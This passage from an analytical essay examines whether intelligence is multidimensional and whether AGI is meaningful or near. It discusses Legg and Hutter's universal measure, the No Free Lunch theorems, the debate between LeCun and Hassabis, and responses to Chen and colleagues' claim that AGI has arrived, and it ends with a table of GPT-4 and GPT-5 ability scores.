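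Machine B dominates the person, so it comes out ahead whatever weights we use. Machine A and the person are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other. Machine A is ahead with equal weights, but the person is ahead when visual puzzles get half the weight. If mathematics and writing share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips when visual puzzles count for about 38 per cent of the total. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of any two incomparable agents, because either one comes out ahead if nearly all the weight is on something it does better.

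This part of Kelly's argument works. If someone says that Machine A is smarter than the person, we need to know how they weight the different dimensions. But that doesn't make the statement meaningless. A company that needs a mathematician has good reason to weight mathematics heavily and can truthfully say that Machine A is better for its purposes, though this doesn't show which of the two is smarter in general.

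### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Is there a set of weights that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes? Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to find one. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms mean the following.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A person, a chess program and a coin-flipping machine all count.
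- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only include environments where the total can never exceed 1, so no environment can swamp the others by handing out enormous rewards.
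- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
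- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next.

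The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue.

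Legg and Hutter's measure has infinitely many dimensions, one for each environment, yet it gives every agent a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the agent's scores across all environments, and the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. So intelligence can have many dimensions and still be measured on a common scale, though it is harder to establish whether this scale is the right one.

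Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in general. Researchers could only estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

The weights are also open to dispute. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. It is odd to use simplicity to decide how much a task matters. A full description of running a hospital would be very long, so that task would count for almost nothing in the sum, while trivial games would count for a great deal.

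### Why the score depends on the reference machine

The most serious problem is the choice of reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of the translator that lets one machine simulate the other. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

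Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. In one possible environment, an agent that goes left on its first move gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent that goes right gets nothing forever. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that starts by going left will then score above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right will score below 0.001, regardless of what else they can do.

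Leike and Hutter could produce almost any ranking of agents by changing the measure's reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine, but it can score close to zero if the measure uses a different one. With some machines, an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest score available. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

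Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments that a computer could simulate. If two agents behave differently, there is some point where they would make different choices. One environment leads up to that point, then rewards the first agent forever for its choice and never rewards the second, while another environment does the reverse. So if "smarter" meant better at every conceivable task, people wouldn't be smarter than a machine that does nothing. That is a good reason to reject this standard and compare agents on tasks that somebody has a reason to care about.

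### No equal units

People may agree that one model is better than another but be unable to say how much better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that measuring the difference requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better. Similarly, the footballer Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than an average child, but football has no natural unit for measuring these gaps.

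The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a numerical scale, but the spacing between them comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to turn scores into capabilities, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well. The models' ranks alone correlate with the index at about 0.97, so the index adds little information beyond their order, at least about the broad trend.

This affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The index has risen in a fairly straight line, while METR's "time horizon", which measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, has risen exponentially. Lewis thinks the two show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. If the time horizon were a true measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all previous AI progress.

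Games are an exception. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it, so the odds of winning provide a real scale. But a model that beats another in 1,000 of 1,001 coding contests isn't a thousand times better at programming.

Without equal units for measuring intelligence, nobody can say that AI is halfway to human level, or that its progress has sped up or slowed down in general. This is a problem both for people who extend a line on a graph until it reaches AGI and for sceptics who say a huge distance remains. Both can still make forecasts about particular tests or tasks, where they can check whether an AI has reached a stated level.

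### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) go further than Kelly and argue that we should stop arranging AI on a line from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list or weight them, so any single score depends on arbitrary choices. One model of general intelligence might score a system at 3.56, but an equally plausible model would score it very differently.

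They also object to using humans as the standard. People once treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect, then downgraded it when machines mastered it. Humans have a peculiar set of abilities too. We learn languages easily, but we can hold little in working memory, are bad at abstract logic, and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. We would also do poorly on a test made up of the tasks dolphins favour.

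Their case is weaker where they cite Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences to doubt that general intelligence is real, even in people, because most of the abilities Gardner listed turned out to be correlated. But they don't need this claim. They also point out that IQ tests may not track a broad ability in another kind of mind, even if they do in humans. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but few people would conclude from this alone that AGI has arrived.

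Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems". A savant system is superhuman in some areas and falls well short of people in others. Schneider contrasts this with what she calls strict AGI, which behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot would have to get worse at some things to qualify as strict AGI, as well as better at others. AI could therefore become extremely powerful without ever going through a human-like stage, and anyone who is waiting for that stage as a warning might be caught off guard. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel have reservations about the word "savant", because of its history as a stereotype of autistic people. They prefer to call AI a "strange intelligence".)

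If AI is strange in this way, we should expect it to make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that labeled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. When people think one of two equal lines is longer, we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence, even though a machine might easily avoid that mistake.

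They conclude that bizarre failures don't, on their own, show that a system lacks general intelligence. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may just have an odd blind spot, but one that fails at many different tasks involving, say, learning from experience has a real gap in its abilities. Errors help the sceptics' case when they form a pattern, and the sceptics also need to show that the pattern is hard to fix.

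Like Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think future AI is much more likely to be savant-like than to outperform us at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems work differently. This is a reasonable guess, but different designs don't guarantee that each will have strengths the other lacks. Calculators, for example, work nothing like a human brain and are better than any person at long division.

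### Humans and chimpanzees

Another reply to Kelly is that it may not matter very much whether a machine exceeds people in every relevant dimension. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this reply in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes. Russell starts with Felten's point that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, then says that this "rather strong assumption is not necessary". Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell writes is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees and to all the species that we have already wiped out.

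Slate Star Codex says this shows that Kelly's argument proves too much. An argument that implies humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees must have something wrong with it. This objection doesn't depend much on whether Russell is right about chimpanzees' memory, since the squirrel example would support it too.

Russell's example also suggests a way to choose the weights. Humans have enormous power over chimpanzees because we are better at things like language, planning and building tools, and no amount of skill at remembering digits makes up for that. If we want to know what effects an AI will have, the abilities that matter are the ones that produce those effects, and which ones do is partly a question of fact. Russell agrees with Kelly that some comparisons are hopeless. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he says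 it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine.

But the chimpanzee example can't show that AGI is near. Russell wanted to show that superhuman AI could be dangerous, whenever it comes. A sceptic can accept his whole argument and still say that machines are like the chimpanzee, with an excellent memory but without the abilities that matter.

### Is general intelligence already here?

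Chen and colleagues think that machines already have those abilities. In their *Nature* article, they accept much of what the sceptics say about intelligence, including that it comes in degrees and has no sharp boundary, and use it to argue that AGI has arrived. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They say we can still recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

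They look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. In an account for the University of California, Johnson writes that they don't require an AI to be perfect, master every task, work like a human mind or surpass humans. No individual person is perfect or masters every task either.

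Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
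- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever achieve.

They judged in February 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that this was enough to count as general intelligence, since we credit other people with it on much weaker evidence. But the tiers resemble the kind of ladder that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. A strange intelligence could win an olympiad and still lack some practical skill that every adult has, so reaching a higher tier doesn't guarantee having all the abilities in the lower ones.

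One objection Chen and colleagues answer is that language models have no bodies. They reply that we would still call an alien intelligent if it only contacted us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that their article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues chose a human standard, so they can't easily dismiss part of it as biased towards humans.

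Another objection is that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this dismisses the objection much too quickly. A *generally* intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues those goals, so an oracle that never does this might be intelligent but not generally intelligent.

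Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. They answer that humans have false memories and cognitive biases too. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that models make quite different kinds of mistakes from people. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, that difference is not enough to rule out general intelligence. Another commenter makes the better point that a human expert can usually tell you where their knowledge ends, so you know when to be careful. That is a separate ability, and models could be bad at it even if they made no more mistakes than people do.

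### The replies to Chen and colleagues

*Nature* published several responses. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longest version of one of them, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition. Benchmarks can't establish such competence, because developers train their models for the tests, and models that do well on them can fail in real situations that are only slightly different.

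This is a serious objection, and Legg and Hutter's measure supports it, since an agent that only does well in familiar environments would lose points in all the others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite weaker evidence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but electricity also took decades to make factories more productive.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgement while the models tended to be confident anyway. This is an important difference in behaviour, so it would lower the models' scores on a good enough test. It doesn't show that the inner process matters apart from its effect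 on behaviour. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on, explicitly don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside".

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, does think the process matters. We built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks this sufficiently explains their behaviour. We have no such explanation for human behaviour, so he argues that we have to credit people with intelligence. By the same test, however, people would stop being intelligent as soon as neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing how engineers train a model also doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

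The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more careful version of the argument on Daily Nous. A large enough table of stored answers could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. When another person talks sensibly, we infer that they are thinking because we know they are built like us, but we don't have that evidence for a machine. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) likewise traces the claim that AGI is here to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. Maudlin may well be right about the meaning of "intelligence". But most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would meet them whether or not it was thinking.

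*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, makes the simpler objection that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense and not in another. This seems right, and it is a problem for Chen and colleagues in particular. If general intelligence comes in degrees and doesn't require a human profile, they can reasonably conclude that language models have a good deal of it. It is much harder for them to say that the models have reached *human* level, because that means comparing two very different profiles, and the answer will depend on how much weight each ability gets.

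### No single finishing line

Kelly's objection does rule out a precise moment when machines become smarter than people. Suppose a machine overtakes the average person at mathematics in 2025, at writing in 2028 and at visual puzzles in 2040. People who require it to be better at all three will say it became smarter in 2040, while people who average the abilities will choose an earlier date that depends on the weights. No further fact could show who is right. A forecast of "human-level AI" therefore needs a list of abilities and a rule for combining them.

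Once someone lists the abilities that count as intelligence, a machine can turn out to be better than people at all of them, although a longer list makes this harder. The machine could also change a great deal before it surpassed people at all of them. For example, if it could write and do mathematics well enough by 2030, a publisher and a bank could both replace most of their staff that year, even if it couldn't solve the puzzles on the list until 2040.

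## Are human minds general, and must specialists beat generalists?

Kelly doubts that one machine will ever be better than people at everything. On the blog The Technium, Kelly compares an all-purpose mind to a Swiss-army knife, which does many jobs adequately and none of them very well. Engineers have to make trade-offs in anything they build, so a mind designed to do everything will do each job worse than a mind specialised for it. Kelly thinks we overlook this because we wrongly believe that our own minds are general-purpose.

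Even if specialists always beat generalists, that wouldn't be enough to prevent AGI, which only has to match people. A general model could lose every game to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player. To prevent AGI, the trade-off between generality and performance would have to be severe enough to keep a general machine below human level at something important.

### LeCun and Hassabis

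Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that human minds are specialised. He made the case in December 2025 on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which only seems general to us.

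LeCun's main example was chess. A good player has to search a branching tree of moves and replies, and people don't have the memory or speed to search much of it, so "we suck" at chess. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that some mathematicians used to make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do much better.

LeCun also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks people find hard are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't match a cat's physical skills. The usual explanation is that movement and vision evolved over a very long time and now feel effortless, while evolution has had hardly any time to shape our ability to do calculus. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. This supports LeCun's view that human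 minds are much better suited to some tasks than others. It also gives sceptics a reason to expect slow progress on physical skills, though many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which is the standard behind Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both have this ability because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program any other computer can. A person with enough time and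 paper could do the same by following the program's instructions by hand.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but human chess impresses him more than it does LeCun. He argues that although the champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors then gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

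Human minds can indeed learn to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. If a problem is to learn a rule that sorts things into two groups by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible combinations of features and 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. With 100 features, a typical rule is just a list of about 10^30 arbitrary answers, which no person or computer could learn. The argument shows that human minds aren't universal, but Hassabis never claimed they were, and it leaves open how good they are at problems that have some pattern.

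Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". LeCun and Hassabis were closer on the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both doubted that language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" AGI. Someone can therefore believe that human minds are general and still think that AI is far from human-level intelligence.

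### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither companies nor academics agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead.

Those who doubt that human minds are general say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They add that an average educated person can't play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. But these comparisons test excellence rather than breadth. A family doctor, for example, is a generalist even though a surgeon is better at operating.

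They then examine seven definitions of AGI and ask whether each is feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject four as inconsistent, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that matches a well-educated adult, and Hassabis's, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They object that these definitions are presented as general but cover only some tasks, mostly human ones. This objection is only to the word "general", and it doesn't affect how hard it would be to build a machine that matched a well-educated adult.

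They reject two more definitions as infeasible. This is fair to Legg and Hutter's, because no finite machine could do well in every computable environment. But the other, from *Levels of AGI*, only asks for human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call this "not realizable with finite resources", which is hard to accept when people do a wide range of tasks with finite brains. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their list, once under another source's name, and they call it inconsistent the first time and unmeasurable the second. (They do say that a definition can fail in several ways and that they give only one.)

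Superhuman adaptable intelligence is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, and they leave open what counts as useful. Taken literally, their definition sets a harder target than most definitions of AGI, which only require a machine to match people. So Goldfeder and colleagues reject AGI as a goal without saying that powerful AI is far off. LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

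LeCun calls forecasts of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" because he thinks language models are the wrong design. He argues, among other things, that language models' errors compound, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat this argument. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)^n. At a 1 per cent error rate, that chance is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, but a model that checks its work can. METR has also found that models can complete longer and longer tasks.

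Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal most resembles a definition that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after ten million. The quick learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, as long as nobody built knowledge of the game into it. Deep Blue would score badly on this definition too, because its engineers supplied its knowledge of chess.

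LeCun has used a similar idea to argue that current language models aren't intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

But a slow learner can still become very capable. A language model is trained on far more text than any child hears, but it can write better than most adults. Slow learning is also less of a problem for a machine than for a person, because a developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies. Slow learning matters most for work that nobody could have prepared the model for, such as an unusual job at one company.

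### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, as showing that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If you have tried six kinds and disliked them all, there are four possibilities for the other two. The table shows what share of those two you would get right in each case with each prediction.

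| Your prediction | Neither is tasty | Only the first is tasty | Only the second is tasty | Both are tasty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each prediction is right half the time on average, even though after six bad bowls it seems sensible to predict that neither is tasty and perverse to predict that both are.

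The theorem generalises this to any finite set of cases, each with one of two labels, and any learning algorithm, meaning a fixed rule that turns examples into predictions. If the algorithm is given the labels of only some of the cases, it will get exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight on each. This is because, for any unseen case, half of the labellings that fit the examples give it one label and half give it the other, so either prediction is right in half of them.

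A similar theorem applies to search. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that a program looking for the lowest point in a landscape does no better by going downhill than by going uphill, on average over all possible landscapes.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the result with a graph, where each algorithm's curve shows how well the algorithm does on each possible problem. The curves can be low and wide or tall and narrow, but the area under each is the same. This seems very similar to Kelly's contrast between a Swiss-army knife and a specialised tool.

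But if the theorem described the real world, specialists would do as badly as generalists. A program that had studied a million medical scans would do no better on the next scan than a coin toss, because it could learn nothing about new scans from past ones.

### Real problems have patterns

The theorem depends on giving every possible labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to assume this, and they quote earlier critics who said it describes a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

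Wolpert weights all possible problems equally as a mathematical tool, and doesn't claim that real problems are distributed this way. But he adds that showing the world isn't random doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well when its built-in assumptions suit the problems it is applied to, so a general learner is possible only if the problems we care about have enough in common for one set of assumptions to suit them all.

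Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data has structure that random data lacks. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Random data almost never has a short description. If we pick a long string of ones and zeros at random, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string produces it is at most about one in 500,000. But Goldblum and colleagues could substantially compress the labels from most of the real image and tabular datasets they tested.

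They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the sequences became more complex, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained networks with random parameters favoured simple sequences to some extent.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used a type of neural network designed for images to predict things like flight delays and clicks. They turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel for each number. The network made good predictions even though the pictures looked nothing like photographs and the arrangement of their pixels had no meaning. The researchers conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real models, and that nobody should use them to argue that machine learning can't be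 largely automated.

Wolpert's objection to similar arguments is that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption, which nobody has proved will hold for the next problem. He is right, but people can't prove it either, and they still manage to learn. Goldblum and colleagues also accept that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have limits. For example, a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many simple procedures that need more steps.

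Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that doesn't need equal weights. For any fixed learning algorithm, there is some problem that it fails to learn and another algorithm learns well, so no algorithm is best at everything. But a machine could fail only on problems that look like television static and still be better than people at law, physics and cooking. To show that AGI is impossible or far off, a sceptic would have to show that some of the failures must fall on tasks that people can do, and the theorem doesn't show that.

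Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem as a point about energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a separate argument, though, and it assumes that every task needs its own share. In practice, many tasks draw on the same skills, just as someone who has learned to read can use that skill on every new book.

### How much do trade-offs matter?

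The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a looser argument in a 2017 essay, later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel accepts that the theorem doesn't account for how likely different problems are, so he proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", that getting better at some things generally means getting worse at others. He asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such a creature, he argues, but evolution could never produce it. He thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker and factors enormous numbers.

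This argument is about superintelligence, which has to be far better than humans at everything. Hoel still thinks superintelligence is impossible, but in a later note he says he now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, so even he doesn't think the principle rules out AGI.

The principle is also less restrictive than it sounds. A modern family car is faster, safer and more economical than a car from 1920, even though engineers still have to trade speed against fuel. Trade-offs only become unavoidable once a design is as good as it can be overall, and nobody has shown that the human brain is close to that point. One reader of Hoel's essay compares intelligence to speed, noting that machines can go much faster than people even though nothing can go faster than light.

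*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and Hoel, gives reasons to think the brain is well short of the limit on intelligence. A human brain has to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal, and evolution shaped it for winning friends and mates as well as for solving problems. A machine could be designed without these constraints. The post also argues that if mental abilities mostly traded off against each other, people who are good at one would tend to be bad at others, but human abilities are positively correlated.

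This last argument is weaker than it looks, because abilities could compete within each brain and still be correlated across people, if some brains are better overall. Similarly, rich people tend to have both better houses and better cars than poor people, although everyone has to choose how to divide their money. But this doesn't help the sceptics much, because an AI company can give its next model a bigger budget than the last one.

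### General and specialised models in practice

Some AI research supported Hoel's argument when he wrote his essay. He described work by Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

Since then, general systems have taken over many jobs from specialised ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers used to design separate methods for images and for text, then replaced them with neural networks. At first, engineers used different types of network for different kinds of data, but transformers can now handle all of these kinds.

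Mathematics provides a more recent example. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary English. Google had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning, so it was partly a specialist too. But the company got a better result by adding some specialisation to a general model than by building specialists.

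Specialised systems are still ahead in some areas. Dedicated programs play chess far better than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and LeCun said in 2026 that models that work well for proteins "are really specialized". This is good evidence for Kelly's claim that specialists beat generalists, but it has little to do with human-level AI. Hardly anyone could work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, so a general model could be very bad at this and still match people.

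If learning one task made a model worse at others, that would be more of a problem for AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 review which found that training on several tasks at once helps when the tasks have a shared structure, but can hurt when they compete for the network's limited capacity or pull its parameters in different directions. The possible trade-off that Hardy and colleagues found between following instructions and one kind of reasoning may be an example. Even so, developers have made models that are better than their predecessors at most things.

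Engineers can also reduce the conflict by putting specialists inside a general system. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, which did better when training data was scarce, with a larger one that did better when it was plentiful. They set the combination to favour the small network unless the large one fitted the data better, and it did well in both situations. They also calculated that a program could choose the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. The chosen model's error rate on new examples would have a more than 99 per cent chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate.

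Some language models do something similar internally, sending each input to a few of the many smaller networks they contain. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a point in favour of specialisation. They accept that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry might match a specialist at proteins if it "internally recovers specialization". But most people define AGI by what a system can do, however its parts are arranged, so the advantage of specialists is no obstacle to it. A hospital can treat a wider range of illnesses than any one doctor because it employs many kinds of doctor. A language model can likewise use a chess program to play chess.

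Somebody still has to build each specialist, and that is much easier for chess than for managing a team. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each with an immediate result, but a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

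## Which human abilities do AI systems still lack?

The argument from the many dimensions of intelligence holds only if AI systems still fall well short of people at something AGI requires and more computing power cannot close that gap. Several groups have looked for such gaps, and a few they found have since closed.

### Ten abilities, one score

Hendrycks and colleagues scored the ten abilities in their definition of AGI by adapting tests that psychologists use on people, so many of the questions are easy. A model might have to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, find a path through a maze, or recall what it discussed with someone yesterday. OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025 scored as follows.

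| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

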